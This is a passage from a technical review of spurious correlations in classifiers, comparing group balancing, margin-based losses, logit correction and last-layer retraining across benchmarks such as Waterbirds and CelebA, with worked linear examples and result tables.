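Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested the main methods on all four benchmarks in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method and ran each combination five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The "weak regularisation" column shows how the average changed when they allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping.

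| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Weak regularisation | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | −9.4 | 39 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | −12.0 | 33 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | −1.5 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | −10.3 | 39 |

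With good tuning, subsampling and group-balanced sampling are almost equally accurate. Without regularisation, only subsampling keeps its accuracy, as the theory predicts for a method that changes the solution training converges to. In long runs, the worst-group accuracy of the reweighting methods peaked early and then fell, while subsampling was more stable. But plain ERM also lost 9.4 points, so weak regularisation must do some harm unrelated to example weights.

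The two methods may perform so similarly in the tuned runs partly because a short run of balanced sampling is a kind of subsampling. The best such run on Waterbirds stopped after three epochs. By then it had made about 3,600 draws, with replacement, from the 3,498 images of landbirds on land, so it had used only about 64% of them.

Subsampling did poorly on MultiNLI, nine points behind group DRO. Only 7% of the sentence pairs there contain a negation word. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that such a mild correlation doesn't justify discarding more than 95% of the pairs, as subsampling does, because the classifier needs them to learn the other features.

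Balancing the classes instead of the groups can lower worst-group accuracy. Subsampling to equal classes gave an average worst-group accuracy of 69.6%, below plain ERM's. On Waterbirds, it keeps only 30% of the landbirds, which leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that oversampling the smaller class or upweighting its loss during fine-tuning could lower worst-group accuracy as training went on, until it was no better than without balancing. Discarding data worked better in some cases, depending on how the groups were spread across the classes.

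### Requiring larger margins from the minority

In an appendix, Nagarajan and colleagues propose making the minority harder to fit. Their balanced max-margin classifier multiplies each minority margin by a constant $c<1$ before maximising the smallest margin. This is the same as solving

$$\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\,(w\cdot x)\ge1\;\text{(majority)},\qquad y\,(w\cdot x)\ge\frac1c\;\text{(minority)}.$$

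In the worked example, with majority points at $(y,2y)$ and minority points at $(4y,-2y)$, both constraints hold with equality and the solution is

$$w_c=\frac{1+1/c}{5},\qquad w_s=\frac{4-1/c}{10}.$$

| $c$ | Classifier $(w_c,w_s)$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.3) |
| 1/2 | (0.6, 0.2) |
| 1/4 | (1, 0) |
| 1/8 | (1.8, −0.4) |

At $c=\tfrac14$ the classifier ignores the background. At $c=\tfrac18$ it uses the background in the opposite direction, and now misclassifies any image that has the majority's background and a core value of less than 0.44 in the direction of the label. As $c$ goes to zero, this threshold rises towards 1, the core value of the majority images.

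Nagarajan and colleagues say only that $c$ should be "sufficiently small", but the right value in this example is $k$, the ratio of the two norms. The same is true for other core values as long as there is a single core feature. Calculating $k$ requires knowing which features are core, which nobody knows for photographs, so in practice one would have to tune $c$ on validation data with group labels. The appendix doesn't test the rule.

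Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021) give a loss that can lead gradient descent to this kind of classifier, in *Label-imbalanced and group-sensitive classification under overparameterization*. For an example in group $g$ with margin $m$, their vector-scaling (VS) loss is

$$\omega_g\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\iota_g-\Delta_g m}\big).$$

The factor $\omega_g$ is an ordinary loss weight, and the shift $\iota_g$ acts like another weight of $e^{\iota_g}$ once the margin is large, so neither changes the classifier that gradient descent approaches. The factor $\Delta_g$ does change it, because multiplying a group's margins by $\Delta_g$ has the same effect as multiplying all of its features by $\Delta_g$. Gradient descent then approaches the max-margin classifier for the rescaled data, which is the balanced rule when $\Delta_g=1$ for the majority and $\Delta_g=c$ for the minority.

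The worked example still has an exact solution with these factors if we replace the logistic loss with the exponential loss. The table shows the ratio $w_s/w_c$ when there are a thousand majority points per minority point.

| Time $t$ | Weight of 1,000 on the minority | Margin factor of 1/4 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.97 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.31 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
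| Limit | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

With the margin factor alone, the limit is correct, but the statistical skew keeps the ratio above 0.5, so the point $(y,-2y)$ stays misclassified until well past $t=1{,}000$. The factor initially slows learning on the minority group, because it makes that group's gradient four times smaller. With both changes, the classifier classifies the point correctly from about $t=1$.

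### Logit correction and its claim to treat both skews

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, use an additive shift of the same kind as $\iota_g$. Let $\hat P(y,a)$ be the estimated share of training examples with label $y$ and spurious attribute $a$, and let $y'$ be the other label. For two classes, their loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+\frac{\hat P(y',a)}{\hat P(y,a)}\,e^{-m}\right).$$

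For a waterbird on land, the fraction is $3{,}498/56$, or about 62. For a landbird on land, it is $1/62$.

The correction removes the statistical skew at the start of training. When all the margins are zero, it multiplies each example's gradient by a factor proportional to $\hat P(y',a)/(\hat P(y,a)+\hat P(y',a))$. Multiplying this fraction by the group's size gives about 55 for each kind of bird on land and about 157 for each kind on water. The gradient contributions to the background weight therefore cancel, so the first step doesn't change that weight.

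Liu and colleagues argue that the loss also reduces the geometric skew, because it encourages a larger margin on minority examples. For a waterbird on land, the extra margin is $\ln 62\approx4.1$. They support this by measuring training margins on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. The majority had larger margins than the minority under ERM, but the minority had much larger margins under logit correction.

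For a linear classifier on separable data, though, this argument doesn't hold in the limit. The extra margin is a fixed amount, so it becomes negligible as the margins grow, like the 6.9 that a weight of 1,000 added in the worked example. Logit correction can therefore enlarge minority margins during training without changing the limit, and it probably helps because training stops well before that limit.

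The method doesn't need group labels on the training images. A second network learns to rely on the spurious attribute, using a loss that gives more weight to the examples it already classifies confidently, and its predictions replace the missing labels. Liu and colleagues prove that, when the group shares are correct and each image has one definite attribute, the ideal minimiser of their loss maximises the average of the group accuracies, which isn't quite the same as maximising worst-group accuracy.

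Logit correction, combined with a method of mixing images, reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, which uses the true group labels, reached 91.4% and 88.9%. Liu and colleagues also tested the loss without image mixing on bFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which the label is age, the spurious attribute is gender, and 0.5% of the images belong to the minority. The loss raised minority accuracy from 56.9% to 66.5%. Learning from Failure, which uses a similar pair of networks but reweights the loss instead of correcting the logits, reached 62.2%.

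### Synthetic minority examples

If the trouble is that the minority has too few distinct examples, one can try to make more. The most direct way is to give a majority example the other background. In the worked example, this turns $(y,2y)$ into $(y,-2y)$. Adding that point to the training set gives the constraints

$$w_c+2w_s\ge1,\qquad w_c-2w_s\ge1,$$

and the max-margin classifier becomes $(1,0)$. No choice of $c$ is necessary, because the new point has exactly the core value that the minority was missing. Nagarajan and colleagues built their control datasets in this way, with every digit appearing on both backgrounds.

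They could do this because they had added the backgrounds themselves. In ordinary photographs, someone first has to separate the core feature from the background. Some methods use generative models to produce whole images. Disentangled feature augmentation (DFA), by Lee and colleagues (2021), needs less computation because it swaps features inside the network. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, DFA reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.7% on Waterbirds and 84.1% on CelebA without group labels for training. DFA also reweights the loss, so these results don't measure the effect of swapping alone.

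Group MixUp, the mixing method that Liu and colleagues combine with logit correction, needs no such separation. It replaces a minority image $x_i$ with a blend of that image and a majority image $x_j$ of the same class:

$$x'=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \lambda\text{ uniform between }0.5\text{ and }1.$$

This blending can't remedy the geometric skew for a linear classifier, although they present it as a further remedy. If both original points have a margin of at least 1, so does every blend of them, so the blends add no new constraint. In the worked example, the midpoint of a majority and a minority point is $(2.5y,0)$, and the weight vector $(0.4,0.3)$ already gives it a margin of exactly 1.

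Blending pixels differs from blending a deep network's features, so Group MixUp could still help in practice. On bFFHQ, it raised minority accuracy from 56.9% to 63.2% when used alone, and from 66.5% to 69.7% when added to logit correction. But these gains may come from ordinary data augmentation, which makes individual images harder to memorise.

The full method improved accuracy most where the minority was rarest. The table shows percentage accuracy on test sets with groups of equal size, for a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours.

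| Minority examples per 100 majority examples | ERM | DFA | Logit correction with Group MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.2 | 65.2 | 71.3 |
| 1 | 52.1 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| 2 | 65.9 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| 5 | 82.2 | 89.7 | 91.2 |

Another option is to change how the network represents the examples it already has. *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024) analyses the best linear classifier for Gaussian features in terms of each feature's separability, which is how far apart the feature's two values are relative to its noise. In a synthetic task where the spurious feature matched the label in 99.9% of training examples, Wang and Wang started with a separability of 2 for the core feature and 5 for the spurious one. Accuracy on test data without the correlation was 52.8%. It rose to 82.7% when they raised the core feature's separability to 5, and to 97.0% when they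 also lowered the spurious feature's to 2. They use this finding to design a penalty on the network's last-layer features, and report results comparable to group DRO without any reweighting.

### Giving every example the same margin

Puli and colleagues blame the max-margin preference itself. A max-margin classifier only needs every margin to be at least 1, so the margins of different groups can differ widely. They propose a preference for uniform margins instead. The synthetic data from their failure experiments combine a perfect core feature with a background feature and noise features. They prove that on this data, if there are fewer features than examples, any linear classifier with the same positive margin on every training example must put all of its weight on the core feature.

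The core feature adds the same amount, $w_c$, to every margin. The background adds $Bw_s$ to the majority's margins and subtracts it from the minority's. To make all the margins equal, a classifier would have to use the noise to cancel this difference exactly in every example, which it can't do with fewer weights than examples.

Exact equality is hard to impose, so Puli and colleagues use losses that fall until the margin reaches some threshold and then rise. They call these losses MARG-CTRL, short for margin control, and test four of them:

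- **σ-damp** multiplies the margin by $1-\sigma(m/T)$ before applying the logistic loss, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $T$ sets the scale. The loss is lowest at a margin of about $1.28T$. (The paper gives $0.278T$, which is the value of the damped margin at that point.)
- **σ-stitch** is the logistic loss up to a threshold $u$. Beyond it, the loss treats a margin of $m$ as if it were $2u-m$.
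- **marg-log** adds the penalty $\lambda\log(1+f(x)^2)$ to the logistic loss.
- **SD**, or spectral decoupling, adds $\lambda f(x)^2$. Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed this penalty for gradient starvation. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best margin is about 1.2.

The margins no longer grow without limit, so the usual convergence to the max-margin classifier doesn't apply. On the synthetic data, σ-damp gave almost perfect test accuracy, while accuracy with the logistic loss stayed below 40%. The new loss may have helped mainly by avoiding slow convergence rather than by changing the limit, because the earlier estimate implies that the max-margin classifier for these data would also have been nearly perfect.

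On the benchmarks, all four losses beat the ERM runs in the same study. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. In each cell, the first number is for models chosen using group labels on the validation data, and the second is for models chosen using class labels only.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ERM | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
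| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| SD | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

These gains depend on the baseline. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% on Waterbirds with plain ERM, five points higher than the best result here. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and strong weight decay also keep margins from growing, so well-tuned ERM has a similar effect to their losses. Consistent with this, their best ERM run on CelebA had a loss of about 0.4 on both the majority and the minority, and it scored 20 points higher than a run with a smaller learning rate.

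The theory also depends on the core feature having the same strength in every example. In the worked example, where the minority's core value is four times the majority's, the classifier $(0.4,0.3)$ gives every training point a margin of exactly 1, while the core-only classifier $(1,0)$ gives margins of 1 and 4. A preference for uniform margins therefore selects the first classifier, which relies on the background. The balanced max-margin rule corrects this by making the margins less equal. A deep network could get uniform margins without using the background by first turning every core value into $+1$ or $-1$, but a linear classifier can't.

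Core features that are sometimes wrong cause a different problem. Suppose the core feature matches the label in 90% of examples and the background in 95%, with independent errors. No classifier using these two features can give every example the same positive margin. The least-squares fit, which brings the margins as close to 1 as possible, has a weight of 0.32 on the core feature and 0.67 on the background. The best predictor on such data also uses the background, so any loss that rewards training accuracy could lead the classifier to rely on it. Puli and colleagues leave this case open. They note that some CivilComments labels are ambiguous, so the gains there are encouraging, but the theorem does not explain them.

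With more features than examples, many classifiers have uniform margins, including some that use the background, and a preference for small norms can select one of these. Suppose we have 1,000 examples, with a 5% minority, 10,000 noise features and $B=10$. If we treat the noise vectors as perpendicular, the uniform-margin classifier with the smallest norm has $w_c\approx0.03$ and $Bw_s\approx0.80$, so it would misclassify nearly all new minority examples. The benchmark networks are also overparameterised, yet the losses still helped them, so the theorem can't fully explain the improvement.

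### Group labels and discarded data

The choice between these interventions depends largely on whether group labels are available and how much data one can afford to lose.

| Intervention | Group labels for training | Training data discarded | What it needs besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | Required | 81–97% on the four benchmarks | Enough examples in the smallest group |
| Group-dependent margins | Required, or estimated by a second network in logit correction | None | The right size of correction |
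| Synthetic minority examples | Required, or estimated by a second network | None | For swapping, a way to separate core and spurious features |
| Uniform margins | Not required | None | Core features of similar strength |

Methods that don't need group labels for training still benefit from them when choosing a model. On CelebA, the four MARG-CTRL losses did between 4 and 11 points worse when Puli and colleagues chose the models with class labels only. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, subsampling lost 10.4 points on average over the four benchmarks and group-balanced sampling lost 17.2. Labelling the groups in a validation set takes much less work than labelling a whole training set, and these results suggest that the validation set should be labelled first.

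## How far the two skews explain failures of practical networks

The theory of the two skews is about linear classifiers on fixed features, but a neural network learns its features during training. If those features represent the bird, training the last layer is roughly the linear problem that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed. Otherwise, no analysis of the last layer can explain why the network misclassifies waterbirds on land.

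### Is the fault in the features or the last layer?

One test is to keep the trained features and correct only what comes after them. In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) tried two such corrections on networks trained by plain ERM. The first retrained the last layer, for instance after discarding majority examples. The second gave each value of the spurious attribute its own decision threshold, because the outputs for different groups differed by a consistent shift. Both were competitive with methods that change the training. With these corrections, increasing model size could improve performance on the worst group instead of harming it.

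The linear theory predicts a consistent shift. In the worked example of geometric skew, the classifier $(0.4,0.3)$ adds 0.6 to the output on one background and subtracts 0.6 on the other. Setting the threshold at 0.6 for the first background and $-0.6$ for the second cancels the background's contribution exactly, but this requires knowing the background of every new image.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested the features more directly in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested them on the usual images and on birds against plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

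| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that had never seen a minority image recognised the birds almost perfectly once there was no background to mislead it.

Kirichenko and colleagues then introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. DFR raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments, 9 to 41 points above ERM. These results are close to those of group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

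Group DRO does not seem to learn much better features than ERM. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared the two by applying DFR to networks trained with each method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO before DFR, and 91.1% and 90.0% after DFR. Across six datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points after DFR. Weight decay also seemed to act mainly on the last layer. On CelebA, ERM without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR and the highest after it.

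The good bird features found after ERM on Waterbirds may come more from ImageNet pretraining than from ERM. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a last layer on balanced Waterbirds images, and reached 88.2%. Training the network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this only to 92.9%. Training on the target data improved the features more clearly on the other image datasets.

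Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks that had not been pretrained. They adapted the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 as the spurious feature and a harder image that always determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, networks with a refitted last layer did almost as well as a network trained without the digit. When the digit always matched, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of zero before refitting. Refitting still recovered the core feature well if the harder image was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

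The learned features can also cause failures. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024) improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining on features from all layers, because networks sometimes discard core information before the last layer. *Freeze then Train* (2022) proves, roughly, that ERM's features are guaranteed to support a good last layer only when the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. The easy tasks meet this condition, but real tasks may not. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network in which ERM fails to learn the core features.

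*Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or its correlation with the label was stronger. The core feature eventually emerged in a separate set of neurons. This delay resembles statistical skew, but it affects how the network learns the features themselves. The exact solution for the four points assumes that the core feature is available from the first step, so it would understate such a delay.

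So most of the recoverable error on the usual benchmarks lies in the last layer, where the linear theory is most likely to apply. But DFR's success doesn't show which skew caused the error, because balancing the groups with new images can reduce both skews at once. The Waterbirds validation set, for example, has 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

### What makes a retrained last layer work

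*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported a "free lunch" that seemed to contradict both explanations. Retraining the last layer on held-out data improved worst-group accuracy even when the groups in that data were not balanced. If data with the original imbalance can repair the last layer, the imbalance can hardly be the main cause of its failure.

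In a December 2025 study, Hill and colleagues looked for an explanation. They first suspected neural collapse, in which all the training examples of a class end up with nearly the same feature vector. Under this hypothesis, majority examples would dominate that vector and bias the last layer. Held-out examples wouldn't have collapsed, so gradient descent on them might find a max-margin classifier that ignored the background.

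The evidence went against this. The ratio of the spread of features within each class to the distance between classes goes to zero under neural collapse, but it didn't approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training. The held-out features also had a spread of the same order of magnitude as the training features.

The retrained layer didn't approach the max-margin classifier either, or did so extremely slowly. Hill and colleagues scaled both weight vectors to length 1 and measured the distance between them:

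$$\left\|\frac{w}{\|w\|}-\frac{w^*}{\|w^*\|}\right\|$$

The distance was still far from zero after ten times the standard number of steps. However, this test used a learning rate of 0.001, while the other retraining runs used 0.01. Ten times as many steps at a tenth of the rate is about the same amount of training, so the test shows where a standard run ends up rather than one ten times longer.

For CivilComments, there may be no max-margin classifier for training to approach. The held-out set has about 22,600 comments, many with ambiguous labels, and BERT provides only 768 features for the last layer. A linear classifier probably can't separate this set. If it can't, the weights converge to a finite minimum of the loss.

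Hill and colleagues also compared each group's test accuracy with the smallest margin among its correctly classified held-out examples. The two were at best moderately correlated (middle column of the table below).

The next experiment varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both the ERM stage and the retraining stage, using values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Classes stayed balanced, and the total amount of data in each stage stayed fixed. For a fair comparison, the ERM baseline also trained on the data held out for retraining. Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out data had better group balance than the ERM data, and it did worse when the balance was worse. The last column shows how closely the worst-group accuracies of ERM and the retrained networks moved together, averaged over the five held-out ratios.

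| Dataset | Correlation of smallest margin with group accuracy | Correlation of ERM with retrained worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | 0.46 to 0.53 | 0.74 |
| CivilComments | −0.14 to 0.06 | 1.00 |
| MultiNLI | 0.21 to 0.50 | 0.80 |

The correlations in the last column don't measure how much of the gain comes from balance, since two accuracies can rise together by different amounts. The stronger evidence is that retraining stopped helping when the ratios were equal. It also didn't help at the benchmarks' original group ratios, where retraining without balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's on all four datasets.

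The "free lunch" gains therefore depended on the experimental setup. On Waterbirds, the earlier experiments used validation images for retraining, and half of those images show a bird on a mismatched background, compared with 5% of the training images. On CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM baseline used a form of class balancing that lowered its worst-group accuracy, which made the later improvement look larger.

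Hill and colleagues explain automatic feature reweighting (AFR) in the same way. AFR retrains the last layer without group labels and weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma\hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the ERM network's probability for the correct label. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $\hat p=0.1$ gets about 35 times the weight of one with $\hat p=0.99$. Minority examples more often have a low $\hat p$, so the weights partly balance the groups.

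### Does slow convergence undermine the max-margin explanation?

These results weaken any explanation that assumes the max-margin classifier describes the trained last layer. The theorem on geometric skew bounds the background weight of the max-margin classifier, but a standard retraining run doesn't reach that classifier. So one can't calculate how much the network relies on the background by putting a benchmark's value of $k$ into the theorem.

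The poor correlation between margins and test accuracy is less of a problem for geometric skew. Hill and colleagues tested whether a larger training margin protects a group from test errors, which geometric skew doesn't imply. In the worked example, the max-margin classifier gives both groups a smallest margin of exactly 1, yet it misclassifies new minority examples with a weak core feature. If anything, the theory predicts that a group's smallest training margin is a poor guide to its test accuracy.

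Convergence is slow, but the geometry causes errors long before the classifier gets close to its limit. With balanced weights, the classifier in the worked example starts to misclassify the point $(y,-2y)$ at $t\approx5.3$, when it is still 0.18 away from the max-margin direction by the measure of Hill and colleagues. That distance falls to 0.07 at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.04 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$.

The results give the finite-time account some support. Its central premise is slow convergence, which explains why the balance of the retraining data matters so much in a short run. But Hill and colleagues changed the group ratios by removing examples, which alters the geometry as well as the weight of each group in the loss. To isolate the statistical skew, they would have had to duplicate examples instead.

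The results also don't rule out memorisation. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, and a last layer with 2,048 features could memorise those too. This may be why unbalanced held-out data didn't help, even though the network hadn't seen it.

Some of their other experiments suggest that geometry matters within ordinary training times. When they balanced the groups while training the full network on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training with oversampling and reweighting, but not with subsampling. This pattern fits the theory of reweighting, and Idrissi and colleagues also saw it in their long runs. Hill and colleagues attribute a similar decline under class balancing to the optimisation dynamics of ERM.

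Subsampling also worked better than the other two methods for retraining the last layer on CelebA. All three balance the loss, so statistical skew can't explain the difference. But subsampling reduces half of the CelebA validation set from about 9,900 faces to 364, so with the same number of epochs and batch size, it takes about 27 times fewer steps. Its advantage may therefore come from the changed geometry, shorter training, or both.

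### Failures that balancing doesn't remove

Spurious correlations, and therefore the two skews, do not appear to cause every failure under a changed distribution. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva (2022) built a dataset without any conceivable spurious correlation between interpretable factors. Classifiers still did worse on the new distribution than on the training distribution.

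This refutes the claim that balancing and data augmentation can close the whole gap. Nagarajan and colleagues claimed only that the skews explain how classifiers come to rely on a spurious attribute, and they expected real tasks to have other failure modes. Also, Lynch and colleagues could balance only the factors they had identified, so a correlation with a less interpretable property, such as a texture, may have remained and produced its own skews.

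*Spawrious* may seem to pose a similar challenge, because its correlations remain even when the classes are perfectly balanced. It consists of about 152,000 generated images of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. In its one-to-one tasks, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images show a background that all the breeds share. At test time, each breed appears on a background that was typical of another breed during training. In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds appear only on one pair of backgrounds during training and the other two only on another pair, and the pairs are swapped at test time.

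The table shows test accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50. CORAL penalises differences in feature means and covariances between training environments.

| Method | One-to-one: easy / medium / hard | Many-to-many: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 / 76.6 / 71.3 | 83.8 / 53.1 / 58.7 |
| Group DRO | 80.6 / 76.0 / 77.0 | 80.0 / 61.0 / 60.9 |
| CORAL | 89.7 / 81.1 / 79.7 | 81.3 / 65.2 / 68.0 |

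All the methods scored 98–99% on the training distribution. The classes are balanced but the groups are not, and both skews are still present. In the many-to-many tasks, the training set has no minority examples. Fitting an empty minority requires no weights, so $k=0$, which is the largest possible geometric skew. A classifier that chose between the two pairs of breeds by background alone would get every test image wrong. ERM got 53% to 84% right, so it must also use the dogs themselves.

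The one-to-one tasks show a limit of group balancing. Suppose that only Labradors appear on dirt during training, while every breed appears on the beach. Giving the beach images as much weight as the others doesn't add any bulldogs on dirt, so "dirt means Labrador" still holds for every training image on dirt. In the four-point task, by contrast, one minority image per class was enough to show that the background doesn't always predict the class. *Spawrious* therefore tests combinations that are missing from training, which is a harder case than rare ones, and its results don't contradict the two-skew account.

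### Networks that learn uncorrelated features

Feature contamination is a more serious limit, because it requires no correlation at all between the background and the label. In *Feature Contamination* (2024), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues study inputs of the form

$$x=\sum_{j\in\text{core}} y\,z_j m_j+\sum_{j\in\text{background}} z_j m_j,$$

where the directions $m_j$ are perpendicular and the strengths $z_j$ are independent of the label $y$. During training, all the strengths lie between 0 and 1. At test time, the background strengths lie between $-1$ and 0, while the core features keep their distribution. The core features alone determine the label, so a good classifier exists.

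The network has two layers, and its neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative inputs with zero. As it trains, many neurons become active almost exclusively for one class. For such a neuron, the average push on its weight along background direction $m_j$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb E\big[(\mathbf 1_{\text{own class}}-\mathbf 1_{\text{other class}})\;\mathbf 1_{\text{neuron active}}\;z_j\big].$$

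The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The background is the same for both classes, so their contributions would cancel if the neuron were active for both. It is mostly inactive for the other class, so a positive contribution remains. Neurons for both classes therefore learn the background along with the core feature.

A network with two neurons illustrates the effect:

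$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_c+x_b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_c+x_b)$$

For a positive example with $x_c=1$ and a training background of $x_b=0.5$, the output is 1.5. If the background changes to $-0.5$, the output falls to 0.5, and at $-1$ it is zero. Both neurons are then inactive, and the network has lost the core feature even though the input still contains it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the training loss becomes small while the loss under the changed background stays large. The theorem is about the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, which equals 1 when the output is zero, so the loss can be large even when most predictions are correct. They also prove that the effect disappears if a linear function replaces ReLU, which agrees with the two-skew theory. Feature contamination could also help explain why a ResNet trained on the CIFAR10 control set, which had neither skew, wasn't completely robust.

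The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the features of CLIP and other pretrained models. The copies matched the originals on the training distribution, but on the ImageNet-based tests they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the difference, because such correlations in the original features should affect the copies and the originals similarly.

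The experiment shows that good target features aren't enough, but it doesn't rule out spurious correlations or establish contamination as the cause. The copies learned to predict CLIP's features from a limited set of images, and in those images the background may correlate with the features. A copy could then use the background to predict a feature that CLIP computes from the object.

Feature contamination is thus outside the claimed scope of the two skews, but it contradicts the stronger idea that a network will ignore any background that doesn't correlate with the label.

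### Incomplete group labels and larger models

Sometimes balancing fails because the group labels describe only part of the spurious correlation. Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, extended the two-skew framework by interpreting existing robust methods as remedies for one skew or the other. In tests of these methods on image datasets, they found that the group labels in standard benchmarks didn't fully capture the spurious correlations. Methods that don't use group labels were also limited, because choosing a model on a validation set requires assumptions about which shift to expect.

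Suppose that a Waterbirds-like dataset has equally many birds of each type on land and on water, but 90% of the waterbirds are swimming and 90% of the landbirds are perching. The four labelled groups are balanced, but posture still has a majority and a minority, with both skews. A failure on perching waterbirds would support the two-skew account, even though it would look like a failure that persisted after balancing. The account is therefore hard to refute with real photographs, because one can always propose another unlabelled attribute. Synthetic datasets like those of Lynch and colleagues are better for testing it.

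*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark could do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks didn't meaningfully measure a method's performance. So if a remedy scores well on Waterbirds, that is only weak evidence that the skew it targets causes failures elsewhere.

Larger pretrained models do better on some of these tests. Izmailov and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA by retraining the last layer of ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network. Across the models they tried, higher average accuracy generally went with higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. But this trend may not hold for every kind of example. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious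 Correlations* that combined benchmark scores can hide cases where it fails.

Hill and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA with Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer about the size of ResNet-50. The last layer again converged very slowly, and retraining helped when it improved the group balance. This extends their findings to another architecture, but not to a larger model. The much larger image-and-text models that Sarridis and colleagues tested in 2026 still had weak groups, but those experiments didn't vary either skew. One could measure the skews' effects in models of that size by fine-tuning them on paired datasets that differ only in how often they repeat the same majority images, as Nagarajan and colleagues did with smaller networks.
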